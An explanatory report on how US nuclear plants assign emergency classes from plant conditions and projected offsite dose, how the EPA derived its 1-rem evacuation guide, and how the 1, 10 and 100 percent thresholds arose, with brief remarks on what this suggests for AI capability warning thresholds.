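# Nuclear Emergency Classes Tied to Projected Offsite Dose, and What They Suggest for AI Capability Warnings

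## The four US emergency classes and how a plant enters one

US nuclear power plants sort emergencies into four classes established by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. In rising order of severity, these are the Notification of Unusual Event, the Alert, the Site Area Emergency and the General Emergency. According to NRC's *Emergency Classification*, the classes group events by their actual or potential consequences and by the onsite and offsite response that follows. The upper two are rare. US plants declared 29 Unusual Events, three Alerts and nothing higher in 2013, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, a post from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group.

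The scheme took shape after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the version that became the NRC's standard in *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980). It calls for plans that would reduce people's radiation dose, and in some cases save lives, across a spectrum of accidents rather than in any single one.

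A plant cannot get an operating licence without such a scheme. NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) sets out 16 planning standards that an applicant must meet, including a standard system of emergency classes and action levels. In practice, plants build theirs from a template published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC. The definitions below come from NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), known as NEI 99-01 Revision 6. The NRC endorsed Revision 7, published in 2024, in September 2025, but the summary of changes in NEI (2024) lists none to the four definitions.

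A larger revision may be coming. In July 2026 the NRC announced a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would open performance-based emergency planning to every type of reactor (NRC, 2026). The rule's executive summary does not address the four classes.

### What each class means

Three of the four definitions use a figure from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA publishes protective action guides, each of which is a projected radiation dose at which it recommends a specific action to protect the public. A projected dose is what a person would receive over a stated period if nobody took any protective action. "The guide" here means the one for evacuation, which starts at 1 rem.

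| Class | State of the plant | Releases to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A potential decline in the plant's level of safety, or a security threat to the facility | None that would need offsite response or monitoring, unless safety systems degrade further |
| Alert | An actual or potential substantial decline in safety, or a hostile act that probably endangers lives on the site or damages equipment | Small fractions of the guide at most |
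| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public, or hostile damage that could bring such a failure about or that blocks access to the equipment | No dose above the guide beyond the site boundary |
| General Emergency | Actual or imminent substantial core damage or melting, with possible loss of containment, or a hostile act that costs the operator physical control of the plant | Doses above the guide offsite, for more than the immediate site area |

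Each declaration also has a stated purpose. An Unusual Event readies the operations staff and ensures that someone has taken the first step of any later response. At an Alert, emergency personnel stand by, monitoring teams can confirm radiation levels, and offsite authorities start to receive current information about the plant. Louisiana's emergency management office, GOHSEP, tells residents in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* that they don't need to do anything at either stage.

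A Site Area Emergency mainly puts responders in position. Staff fill the response centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation close to the plant report to their duty stations. By definition, nobody beyond the boundary should receive a dose above the guide at this stage. Only a General Emergency triggers the protective actions planned in advance for the public, so the step from Site Area Emergency to General Emergency has the largest consequences for the plant's neighbours. NEI warns against underestimating a threat, and also against overestimating it, because an evacuation can itself do harm.

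### Doses, and where they count

The rem is the customary US unit of radiation dose to people. It measures the energy the body absorbs, weighted by how damaging that type of radiation is. One rem is 1,000 millirem, or 10 millisieverts, the unit most other countries use. A chest X-ray delivers about 10 millirem. Natural sources (radon gas, cosmic rays, rock and soil, the body's own potassium) give the average American roughly 300 millirem a year, so 1 rem is a little over three years of natural background. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis delivers about 1 rem. The NRC limits plant workers to 5 rem a year.

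A passing plume can expose people near a plant to radiation in two main ways, which NRC and FEMA treat together. Gamma rays from the cloud and from material it deposits on the ground irradiate the body from outside, while inhaled radioactive material irradiates it from inside. Whole-body dose is the sum of the two, and plant documents call it total effective dose equivalent, or TEDE. The inhaled part is a "committed" dose, which means it includes in advance all the dose the material will deliver over the following decades.

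Thyroid dose has its own figure because the thyroid gland concentrates iodine, and radioactive iodine escapes easily from damaged fuel. It too is a committed dose, mainly from inhalation. Emergency planners consider handing out potassium iodide because it fills the gland with ordinary iodine before the radioactive kind arrives.

The scheme uses the dose at the site boundary, the line or set of points that a plant uses to separate onsite from offsite doses. NEI's template leaves a blank for a "site-specific dose receptor point", which each plant fills in. Other things being equal, the closer the boundary, the smaller the release needed to produce a given dose there.

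### Three barriers

Almost all the radioactive material in a working reactor is in the fuel, behind three fission product barriers. The first is the fuel cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, which surrounds the cladding and consists of the vessel and pipes that carry pressurized cooling water. The third is the containment, the heavy structure that encloses the reactor. Any one of these barriers prevents a significant release if it stays intact.

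Plants can classify an accident by counting the barriers that are lost or potentially lost. In NEI's scheme, the loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert. The loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency. The loss of any two barriers with the loss or potential loss of the third is a General Emergency.

A single reading can affect more than one barrier. Under NEI's guidance, operators of a boiling-water reactor monitor whether they can keep the water level above the top of the fuel. If they cannot, or if they cannot determine the level, the coolant system counts as lost and the cladding as potentially lost. Because two barriers are affected, operators declare a Site Area Emergency, which may happen before any radioactive material has left the building.

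Engineers find it hard to predict how containment, the last barrier, will behave after severe core damage, so NEI does not accept an intact containment as sufficient reason, on its own, to hold back from declaring a General Emergency.

### From class to action level

The class definitions are too general for an operator to apply under pressure, so plants also use initiating conditions and emergency action levels. An initiating condition is an event or plant state that fits the definition of one class. It can be a measurable quantity such as the rate of a coolant leak, an event such as an earthquake, or the status of the barriers. An emergency action level is a preset, observable, site-specific threshold that shows when the plant has met an initiating condition, and therefore which class applies.

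Loss of electrical power illustrates how a plant enters an emergency class. A plant's safety equipment draws alternating current from the grid, or from the plant's own generators if the grid fails, through switchgear called emergency buses. The initiating condition is the loss of power from both sources for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot. The action level restates that condition for a specific plant, in terms of its buses and the indications its operators can see. If the operators see that those buses have been without power for longer than the limit, the plant is in a Site Area Emergency. This classification doesn't require anyone to estimate a radioactive release, and there may not have been one.

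A power cut ranks this high because NEI, drawing on probabilistic safety assessments, found that a prolonged loss of all alternating current contributes significantly to the risk of core damage at many reactors. These assessments estimate how often different chains of failure would damage a core. One such failure occurred at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies and three reactors went on to suffer core damage. Lesser losses of power, which could come before a total one, rank as Unusual Events or Alerts.

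The emergency class depends on the state of the reactor as well as the event. The same total loss of power is only an Alert at a plant that is already shut down and cold, because such a plant holds large volumes of water and has a large staff on hand around the clock during an outage. For the same reasons, NEI removed a condition from the lowest class in 2024, so plant operators no longer declare an emergency when a cold plant is down to its last source of power. The action levels thus reflect judgments about how far a condition is from harm, and the industry revises them as it gains experience.

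Some action levels are based on instrument readings, some on observable events, and some on calculated results. No list covers everything, so the person in charge may also use judgment to declare a class when events fit its definition. If the plant meets several action levels at once, the highest class applies, so meeting two action levels for an Alert still results in an Alert.

### Who declares, and how fast

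The company that runs the plant, called the licensee, declares the emergency class. According to NRC's *Incident response*, licensees classify incidents by plant conditions and the level of risk to the public. An Emergency Director within the company makes the decision. Control room operators are the first to use the procedure, when they may have other critical tasks and little help. The job later passes to a support centre, where the director has advisers and more time to think.

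The NRC allows 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare an emergency, starting when indications show that the plant has exceeded an action level. Some action levels, such as the one for power loss, require a condition to last for a set time. That time runs concurrently with the 15 minutes, and the director should declare as soon as it is clear that the condition will last longer than its limit. NEI goes further, saying that if the director judges that the plant is about to meet an action level, the director should declare as though it already had.

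When an action level depends on an analysis, such as an assessment of offsite dose, the 15 minutes begin only once the result is available. The NRC expects the analysis itself to take a "reasonable period of time" but doesn't specify a number of minutes. A declaration based on a calculated dose can therefore come later than one based on an electrical bus losing power, even if both operators follow the rules.

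After declaring an emergency, the plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. The plant can make recommendations, but government authorities decide whether to alert the public and what to tell people to do. The NRC requires plants to demonstrate that the authorities can promptly decide whether to alert the public. Detailed planning for the plume covers the area within about 10 miles of the plant. State response directors may extend protective actions beyond that area, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*.

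These intervals are short because an accident may develop quickly. NRC and FEMA estimate that a major release could start anywhere from half an hour to several hours after the onset of accident conditions. An operator who used the full time allowed for both steps would notify the state authorities half an hour after the first indication. In the fastest accidents, the release would start as the warning arrived, before evacuation had begun.

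### Harm expected, or the condition before it

A plant can therefore enter the same class in two ways. It can cross a consequence threshold, which is an amount of expected harm, when the projected dose at the site boundary reaches a set fraction or the whole of the guide. It can also cross a precursor threshold, which is a condition that can lead to harm, such as loss of power to the emergency buses or the failure of a second barrier. NRC's glossary entry *Emergency classifications* describes the classes as sets of plant conditions that indicate levels of risk to the public, which suggests that conditions are the primary basis, although the definitions of the upper classes also include a dose.

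The NRC requires action levels to be based on both conditions and instruments inside the plant and monitoring on and off the site. NEI says the overlap is intentional because a dose threshold will catch a release "from whatever cause", including an accident in a spent fuel pool, which the three barriers around the reactor might not cover.

Designers of AI warnings face a similar choice. They can tie a warning to the likelihood and severity of the harm they expect from a system, or to a measured ability, such as how much of AI research the system can carry out unaided. The first kind of threshold needs a credible way to estimate harm from the system's condition, while the second needs good reason to believe that the condition leads to harm. How well have nuclear engineers met each requirement after more than four decades of work, and which could anyone meet for AI?

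## The EPA protective action guide: the dose at which evacuation is justified

A threshold based on expected harm needs a figure for how much harm justifies action. For US nuclear plants, that figure is the protective action guide for evacuation, one of several guides in the EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017).

The guide for evacuating or sheltering indoors is 1 to 5 rem over four days. For relocation, which can keep a household away for months, it is 2 rem in the first year. For replacing drinking water, it is 0.5 rem over a year for most people and 0.1 rem for infants, children, and pregnant or nursing women. These figures differ partly because using bottled water disrupts a family's life far less than leaving home does. They are not based on a single dose at which radiation becomes dangerous.

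The EPA states that the guides don't mark a boundary between safe and unsafe doses or set an acceptable risk for normal times. The routine US limit for members of the public is 100 millirem (0.1 rem) a year above background, a tenth of the evacuation guide. If an accident exposed a plant's neighbours to 0.9 rem, they would receive nine times the annual limit, but the EPA would still not normally recommend evacuating them because it judges that moving a large population is too risky to be justified at that dose.

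The guide is not binding. The EPA intends for officials to weigh it against the circumstances of the incident, and state and local authorities may set their own figures.

### What counts towards 1 rem

The guide is a range of 1 to 5 rem, but evacuation should normally start at 1 rem. The EPA reserves 5 rem for cases where practical or safety problems make leaving harder. Sheltering costs little and carries little risk, so officials may recommend it below 1 rem.

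The guide refers to whole-body dose. The four days begin when the release starts or when officials expect it to start. The EPA chose that period as a reasonable estimate of how long officials need to take measurements, make decisions and prepare longer-term protection such as relocation. Other guides cover contaminated food and water, and exposure after the fourth day.

Officials also have to separate the dose they project from the dose they can still prevent. Suppose they project 1.2 rem over four days for a town, but nobody can leave until the plume has delivered 0.8 rem. Evacuation can't prevent that 0.8 rem, so the EPA advises officials to exclude it and base the decision on the avoidable dose, which here is at most 0.4 rem. A late evacuation is therefore harder to justify than an early one, even though the total projected dose is the same.

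A late evacuation can even add to the dose. The air inside a moving car soon matches the air outside despite closed windows, so people who drive through a short-lived plume may inhale more than they would have at home. People who leave before the plume arrives can avoid the whole dose. The data for a dose projection may not exist that early, so the EPA recommends that plants base their first warnings on conditions inside the plant and use dose projections to refine them.

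### How the EPA arrived at the number

The reasoning dates from the EPA's *Manual of Protective Action Guides and Protective Actions for Nuclear Incidents* (1991), usually known as the 1992 manual after its second printing. The agency set four conditions that any guide should meet:

- People should not suffer acute effects, meaning those that appear soon after exposure and only above some threshold dose.
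- The risk of delayed effects, mainly cancer, should stay within bounds that protect public health adequately in an emergency.
- The guide should be no higher than cost justifies. If an acceptable sum of money can reduce the risk further, officials should spend it.
- Whatever the other conditions imply, the protective action should not endanger people more than the dose it spares them.

Acute effects did not influence the choice of dose, because the EPA assumed that they begin at about 50 rem in adults and 10 rem in a fetus, and the other conditions point to doses well below both.

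The EPA assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. It uses a coefficient of 0.0003 fatal cancers per person-rem (one person receiving 1 rem). The coefficient comes from a 1980 review by a National Academy of Sciences committee, which relied most on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The unrounded estimate was 280 deaths per million person-rem, with a possible range of 120 to 1,200.

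A dose of 1 rem therefore adds 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, the EPA would expect about three of them to die of cancer as a result, with a range of one to twelve. The NRC puts the lifetime risk of dying of cancer at 20 percent, so about 2,000 of the same 10,000 would die of it anyway, and doctors could not tell which deaths the accident had caused.

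The EPA expected the coefficient to rise as researchers reanalysed the survivors' doses, and more recent figures are higher. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports an NRC calculation that 100 millirem a year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 percent. Over a 70-year life, that is about 5 in 10,000 per rem. The 2017 manual still uses the older figure in its account of how the EPA derived the guide.

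The EPA accepts lifetime risks of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 from the routine operation of a single source. It judged that a risk up to ten times higher might be justifiable in an emergency, counting all phases of the accident together. It chose 0.5 rem of avoided dose, a risk of about 2 in 10,000 by its own rounding, which leaves some room for exposure in the following months. The EPA calls this choice "a subjective judgment", which seems unavoidable.

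The EPA estimated that a four-day evacuation would cost $185 a person, including transport, food, shelter, lost income and the wages of the people directing it. In other regulations, the agency had accepted spending $400,000 to $7 million to prevent one death. At a risk of 0.0003 deaths per person-rem, that range equals roughly $120 to $2,000 per person-rem avoided.

Analysts then modelled reactor accidents in which the fuel melts and the containment fails. They assumed that everyone within two miles would leave, along with everyone in a 90-degree wedge downwind, out to the distance where the dose at the centre of the plume fell to a chosen level. Lowering that level enlarges the wedge. For an accident of middling severity, each extra person-rem avoided by the enlargement cost the following:

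| Level at which evacuation stops | Sunny, light wind | Moderate wind | Calm night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered from 5 to 2 rem | $120 | $212 | $560 |
| Lowered from 2 to 1 rem | $276 | $491 | $1,260 |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.5 rem | $550 | $964 | $2,600 |

The cost per rem avoided rises with distance because evacuating each person costs the same $185, while people further out have less dose to avoid. On a calm night the plume is also narrow, so most people in the wedge would not have been under it. People in the outermost band would avoid an average of only 0.07 rem each, and $185 divided by 0.07 rem gives the $2,600 in the last cell.

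If a life is valued at the top of the EPA's price range, setting the evacuation limit as low as 0.5 rem is worth the cost in all but the calmest weather. At the bottom of the range, lowering the limit from 5 to 2 rem is barely worth it even on a sunny day. After considering accidents of three severities together, the EPA concluded that cost supports a limit between 0.5 and 5 rem. Much of that tenfold spread comes from the range of prices put on a life, which further study of reactors would not narrow.

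The EPA had found that driving in an emergency evacuation is about as dangerous per mile as ordinary driving. It assumed a 100-mile round trip, which carries a risk of death of about 9 in a million. Dividing that by 0.0003, the risk of fatal cancer per rem, gives 0.03 rem, the dose at which the cancer risk equals the risk of the drive. Evacuating people to spare them a smaller dose would, on average, kill more of them than it saved. Even the outermost evacuees on a calm night, who would avoid 0.07 rem, are safer leaving, because the cancer risk they avoid is about twice the risk of the drive.

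The EPA set the guide at a projected dose of 1 rem so that evacuation would avoid a dose of 0.5 rem. It assumed that evacuation avoids only half of the projected dose, because people who don't evacuate would presumably shelter indoors, which also protects them.

The guide combines measured quantities, such as deaths per mile driven, with judgments about acceptable risk and the monetary value of a life. The measurements allow a range of doses, and the judgments mostly determine which dose in that range the guide uses. A comparable threshold for AI would need both measurements and judgments.

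### Why the thyroid figure was five times higher

The 1992 manual also recommended evacuation at a projected thyroid dose of 5 rem, five times the whole-body figure. The EPA chose this number to make the guide stricter, although a higher threshold for a single organ may look lenient.

Whole-body dose is a weighted sum of the doses to different organs, and the weights mainly reflect the risk of fatal cancer. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, so the thyroid has a small weight. If officials had looked only at whole-body dose, a release of pure radioactive iodine would not have triggered evacuation until the thyroid dose reached about 33 rem.

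The EPA considered that far too late, because many non-fatal cases of thyroid cancer require surgery to remove the gland. It estimated that each rem to the thyroid carries a 3.6 in 10,000 risk of thyroid cancer, and that about a tenth of cases are fatal. At 33 rem, about 120 people in every 10,000 would develop the disease. At 5 rem, 18 would, and about two of them would die, which is close to the three deaths expected from a whole-body dose of 1 rem. Setting the thyroid threshold at five times the whole-body threshold keeps the risk of death roughly the same and limits how many people need surgery. The resulting 5 rem also matches the EPA's earlier guidance.

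In the three types of reactor accident that the EPA compared, the thyroid dose reached the 5 rem figure when the whole-body dose was only 0.4, 0.7 or 1 rem. In two of the three, officials following the thyroid figure would have evacuated people sooner than the whole-body figure required.

The EPA dropped the thyroid figure for evacuation in 2017. The manual still uses a thyroid dose of 5 rem as the guide for handing out potassium iodide, but that figure now refers to a child's thyroid, and planners should calculate the dose for a one-year-old. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lowered its recommended level from 25 rem to 5 rem in 2001, after reviewing thyroid cancers caused by the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

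### Storms, hospitals and pregnancy

The derivation assumes healthy people on ordinary roads. Where that assumption fails, the EPA allows higher doses before evacuation. The guide can rise to 5 rem in dangerous weather, during another disaster, or for people who are hard to move, such as hospital patients and nursing-home residents. If officials would have to move such people through a storm, they may be justified in delaying evacuation at projected doses of up to 10 rem.

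Under the EPA's coefficient, a dose of 10 rem carries a fatal cancer risk of 3 in 1,000, which is above even the emergency ceiling of about 1 in 1,000. The EPA acknowledges this but accepts the higher risk because the evacuation might kill more of these people than the radiation would. Little evidence supports the multiple of five, however. The EPA had no firm data on how much more dangerous such evacuations are, and it called the figure arbitrary when it introduced it.

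The higher values are easier to defend for hospital patients because those who stay inside already have fairly good protection. A large building blocks 80 percent or more of the external gamma radiation, compared with 10 percent for the ground floor of a wooden house. Many patients are also old, and radiation-induced cancers take years to appear. The EPA estimated that 25 rem would cause about 9 premature deaths per 1,000 people exposed in their twenties and 3.5 per 1,000 exposed in their fifties.

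Sheltering has limits too. A building shields people from gamma rays for as long as its walls stand, but contaminated air leaks in. In an ordinary house with the windows shut, people would receive about 36 percent of the outdoor inhalation dose from a one-hour plume and 83 percent from a six-hour plume. A hospital without power may also be unable to care for its patients, whatever the dose.

The EPA did not set a lower evacuation guide for pregnant women, although it estimated that a fetus is five to ten times as sensitive to radiation-induced cancer as an adult. It reasoned that officials would struggle to evacuate only the pregnant women from a population quickly, and that evacuation is probably riskier for them than for the average person. The EPA also saw no need for a separate evacuation guide for children, since their whole-body doses are typically no more than 15 percent above those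 of adults.

### Deaths from evacuation

Critics of evacuation at low doses can point to Fukushima. According to the EPA, more than 1,000 people died during the evacuations that followed the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and reactor accident in Japan. Most were elderly hospital patients being moved out of areas without power. At 0.0003 deaths per person-rem, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers would have required the evacuations to avert about 3.3 million person-rem, or 3.3 rem for each of a million people.

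In its 1992 derivation, the EPA recognized that anxiety and separation from medical care can kill people who are hard to move, but it quantified only the danger from traffic. Traffic was probably a minor part of the risk for the patients who died in Japan.

Not all 1,000 deaths should be attributed to radiation policy, though. Aftershocks, power failures and damaged routes lengthened the journeys, and hospitals without electricity might have had to move their patients even if no reactor had failed. The EPA's account does not separate these causes. The episode does support the higher guide for people who are hard to move, and perhaps raising it by more than the arbitrary factor of five.

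For the general population, evacuation in the United States has mostly been safe. A 2005 NRC study of 50 evacuations, each of at least 1,000 people, found only one in which the evacuation itself caused a death. But later that year, at least 106 people died as a direct result of the evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita. Poor communication, fear and badly managed traffic had put far too many people on the road, and at least two-thirds of the evacuees had no need to leave.

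The Rita evacuation can be used to check the EPA's assumption of 9 deaths per million evacuees. About 5 million people evacuated during the series of Gulf Coast hurricanes that year. Dividing the 106 deaths in the Houston evacuation by all 5 million gives 21 per million, more than twice the EPA's assumption, and the rate for Rita alone must be higher. A risk of 21 per million is equivalent to 0.07 rem, which leaves no margin for the outermost evacuees on a calm night but a wide one for anyone who avoids 0.5 rem. A guide of 1 rem is therefore still justified even when an evacuation of healthy people is badly run, but the case for clearing a much larger area than the plume will cover looks weaker.

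### Is risk proportional to dose?

The other main objection is to the coefficient itself. The EPA assumes a linear no-threshold model, which takes the slope measured from extra cancers at high doses and extends it down to zero. Pappas explains that below a few hundred millirem, cancers caused by radiation become very hard to tell from all the others.

The health case for the guide depends more on the absence of a threshold than on the exact slope. If the true slope at low doses were only a tenth of the EPA's, avoiding 0.5 rem would still reduce a person's cancer risk by 15 in a million, more than the 9 in a million risk from the drive. Evacuation would remain worthwhile for health, although it would fail the EPA's cost test. But if there were a threshold above 1 rem, evacuating people at 1 rem would prevent no cancers to offset the road deaths.

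The best recent evidence does not point to such a threshold. The International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study are large studies of radiation workers. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, their results so far support a linear association between cumulative dose and some types of cancer, even at low doses, and nobody has established a dose at which the risk falls to zero. That assessment carries some weight because the society represents nuclear professionals, who would have reason to welcome a threshold. The studies are an imperfect guide to accidents, since workers accumulate their doses over years and a plume could deliver 1 rem within days.

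### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has become a matter of federal policy. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he called the linear model flawed. He directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed numbers. The order also targeted ALARA, a principle built on the model that requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit.

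The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which is separate from its proposal on reactor licensing and emergency planning. The rule would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the linear model. The agency wrote that no alternative both had enough scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the proposal as keeping the model as science while changing how the NRC applies it.

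The annual limit for the public would stay at 100 millirem, although the rule would permit case-by-case variances. Operators would no longer have to try to reduce doses already below 25 millirem a year. For doses between 25 and 100 millirem, they could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worthwhile.

Specialists disagree about the likely effect. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had in practice driven doses as low as possible and lost sight of what was reasonable. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering program at Kansas State University, noted that plants now keep public doses well below 25 millirem but doubted that they would necessarily continue without regulatory pressure. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing ambiguity, not lowering the bar on safety (McDermott,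 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

In the proposal, the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for reducing workers' doses, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The EPA's range for evacuation was $120 to $2,000. The figures are not directly comparable, because evacuations cost more today than they did when the EPA set its range. Still, a regulator willing to pay more to avoid each rem has less reason to raise the guide because of cost.

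None of this has changed the guide. The NRC published the proposed rule on 15 July 2026, and it could take effect in early 2027 if the agency finalizes it, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT). The rule deals mainly with routine exposure, and none of the major provisions the NRC lists would change the dose at which officials should evacuate the public. The EPA, not the NRC, sets the guide. The EPA's web page *Protective Action Guides (PAGs)*, updated in June 2025, a month after the executive order, still directs planners to the 2017 manual and its starting point of 1 rem.

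## How the guide became thresholds at 1, 10 and 100 percent

A guide of 1 rem helps officials decide when to evacuate people, but a plant has four classes to choose from, and evacuation belongs only to the highest. The nuclear industry set the dose thresholds for two of the lower classes at fractions of the guide. These are the release thresholds in NEI's Revision 6:

| Class | Whole-body dose above | Thyroid dose above | Basis |
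|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | No figure | No figure | Twice the plant's routine discharge limits, for 60 minutes or longer |
| Alert | 10 millirem | 50 millirem | 1 percent of the guide |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 millirem | 500 millirem | 10 percent of the guide |
| General Emergency | 1,000 millirem | 5,000 millirem | The guide itself |

Either dose, at or beyond the site boundary, puts the plant in the class. All four classes cover gaseous releases, but only the two lower ones also cover liquid releases. An Alert starts at about the dose from one chest X-ray, and a Site Area Emergency at about the dose from four months of natural background radiation.

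The thyroid thresholds are five times the whole-body thresholds because the EPA's evacuation figures had that ratio until 2017. Some states base their decisions on the dose to a child's thyroid and others on the dose to an adult's, so NEI tells plants to adjust the thyroid thresholds to match their state.

The Unusual Event threshold is based instead on each plant's limits for the radioactivity it may discharge in normal operation. A release at more than twice those limits for an hour is an Unusual Event. Operators may not average the release over the hour, so a release at four times the limits for 30 minutes does not count.

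The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), an industry body that later became part of NEI, gave the reasoning in its *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels* (1991). NUMARC acknowledged that the total dose from such a release is very low. It was concerned because failing to stop the release within an hour implies that the staff have lost some control of the plant. The Unusual Event threshold is therefore closer to a precursor threshold than to a consequence threshold, although the plant measures it in radioactivity.

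### The 1980 version used dose rates

In their 1980 criteria, the NRC and FEMA tied the General Emergency to a dose rate of 1 rem per hour at the site boundary. If the projected dose beyond the boundary exceeded the guide, they assigned the plant to the class below, Site Area Emergency. This looks like a mistake, since a dose that justifies evacuation would not have put the plant in the class that leads to evacuation.

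The class definitions of the time, which NUMARC reprinted, partly explain it. A Site Area Emergency could include doses above the guide "near the site boundary", while a General Emergency required such doses over more than the immediate site area. The definitions seem to allow for a narrow strip of land just past the fence where doses might exceed the guide without endangering the wider population.

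A dose rate is quick to read from an instrument, but it doesn't show how long the release will last. If a release delivers 0.5 rem per hour at the boundary for four hours, anyone who stays there receives 2 rem, twice the guide, even though the rate never reaches 1 rem per hour. A puff that delivers 1 rem per hour for ten minutes gives a dose of only 0.17 rem, but it would meet the 1980 rate for a General Emergency. A threshold based on total projected dose correctly ranks the first release as more serious, but it requires someone to estimate the duration.

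NUMARC moved the dividing line to the site boundary, so a plant would declare a General Emergency if it expected doses above the guide anywhere outside it. NUMARC said this would address the concerns of the NRC and offsite agencies about timely declarations.

The definitions do not quite match the numerical thresholds. By 2012 the Site Area Emergency definition no longer had its exception for land near the boundary, but the General Emergency definition still referred to more than the immediate site area. If the definitions are read literally, a plume that exceeds the guide only just outside the boundary fits neither. Under the numerical threshold it is a General Emergency, as is any projected dose above 1,000 millirem at or beyond the boundary point.

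### Where 100 millirem came from

By the late 1980s, plants had more than eight years' experience with the NRC and FEMA criteria. NUMARC's task force collected the action levels of 26 plants belonging to 16 utilities and interviewed people who used them. Its main aim was for different plants to make similar decisions in similar circumstances. The task force considered new classes and a French severity scale, but rejected both. It kept the four classes, treated them as successive bands of rising risk, and tried to define where each began.

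NUMARC set the General Emergency threshold at 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to a child's thyroid, because the EPA recommended protective action above those doses.

NUMARC chose 100 millirem for the Site Area Emergency and gave two reasons. The figure matched the annual limit on public exposure that the NRC was then proposing for its radiation protection rules, and it produced a "desirable gradient" of one order of magnitude between the classes. NUMARC also judged smaller exposures inconsistent with the description of a Site Area Emergency. The thyroid figure of 500 millirem followed from the EPA's ratio of one to five.

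The NRC accepted the next revision, dated January 1992, as an alternative to the 1980 list.

The two reasons give the same threshold only because the proposed annual limit happened to be a tenth of the guide. The discharge limits in force when NUMARC wrote were based on an older figure of 500 millirem a year, which NUMARC also used elsewhere in the same document. If the NRC had kept 500 millirem as the public limit, the Site Area Emergency threshold would have been half the guide under the first reason and still a tenth under the second.

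Neither reason concerns the purpose of a Site Area Emergency. Reasoning like the EPA's on evacuation would compare the cost of staffing the response centres and sending out monitoring teams, including when the accident gets no worse, with the time gained when it does. NUMARC did not make this comparison when it justified the figure. The annual limit is somewhat relevant, because a single release that could give a neighbour the full year's permitted dose is plainly not routine. That is a reason to treat the event as serious, but it would support a threshold of 50 or 200 millirem nearly as well.

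The top threshold is therefore derived, at least to the extent that the guide is, and the Site Area Emergency threshold is stipulated.

### How the Alert became 1 percent

In 1991 the Alert had no dose threshold of this kind. NUMARC based it on the Unusual Event, raising the required release from 2 to 200 times the discharge limits. It also shortened the required duration from 60 minutes to 15 because the release was more serious.

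NUMARC converted both multiples into dose rates at the boundary. The older figure of 500 millirem a year is 0.057 millirem per hour. Twice that is 0.11 and 200 times it is 11.4, which NUMARC rounded down to 0.1 and 10. A release at the Alert rate of 10 millirem per hour would deliver 1 percent of the guide in an hour. NUMARC expected doses of about 10 to 100 millirem in an Alert.

In Revision 6, NEI turned this approximate correspondence into a threshold by replacing the multiple of the discharge limits with a total dose of 10 millirem. The three upper classes now use the same quantity. The change affects long releases most. A release that delivers 5 millirem per hour for ten hours stays below the old rate, but its total of 50 millirem is well above the new threshold.

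The drafters also wanted to document why each initiating condition belonged to its class, according to NEI (2012), a summary of the changes. They translated each class definition into specific criteria, compared every condition with the criteria, and changed the conditions that did not fit. For releases, the criteria are doses above 1 percent of the guide for an Alert, 10 percent for a Site Area Emergency and 100 percent for a General Emergency.

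NUMARC's first reason for 100 millirem was the annual public limit. NEI's later explanation omits that limit and gives the figure as 10 percent of the guide. NEI adds that releases of this size are associated with the failure of systems needed to protect the public. That may well be true, but it would also be true of somewhat larger or smaller releases.

The NRC endorsed the template, which gives the thresholds in millirem, but NEI records that the agency's staff have not endorsed the percentage criteria for any purpose. The percentages fairly describe the existing thresholds, but a plant may not use them to calculate new ones or to justify changing an action level.

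### What tenfold steps buy

The spacing may be most useful because it tolerates error. Releases can differ in size by many factors of ten, and a projection made during an accident could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Suppose the true dose is 300 millirem, well inside the range for a Site Area Emergency. A projection three times too low gives the threshold dose of 100 millirem, and one three times too high gives 900, which is still a Site Area Emergency. If the thresholds were evenly spaced at 333, 667 and 1,000 millirem, a threefold error could move a dose of 800 millirem from Site Area Emergency up to General Emergency or down below Alert.

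However far apart the thresholds are, a small error can change the emergency class when the dose is close to one of them. Mistaking 900 millirem for 1,100, or the reverse, can change whether the plant declares a General Emergency.

The steps can also give responders more time, but only if the release grows gradually. If the projected dose doubles every 30 minutes, it rises tenfold in about 100 minutes, so a plant would pass the Alert threshold more than three hours before the General Emergency threshold. Local authorities would have most of that time to call in staff and prepare an evacuation.

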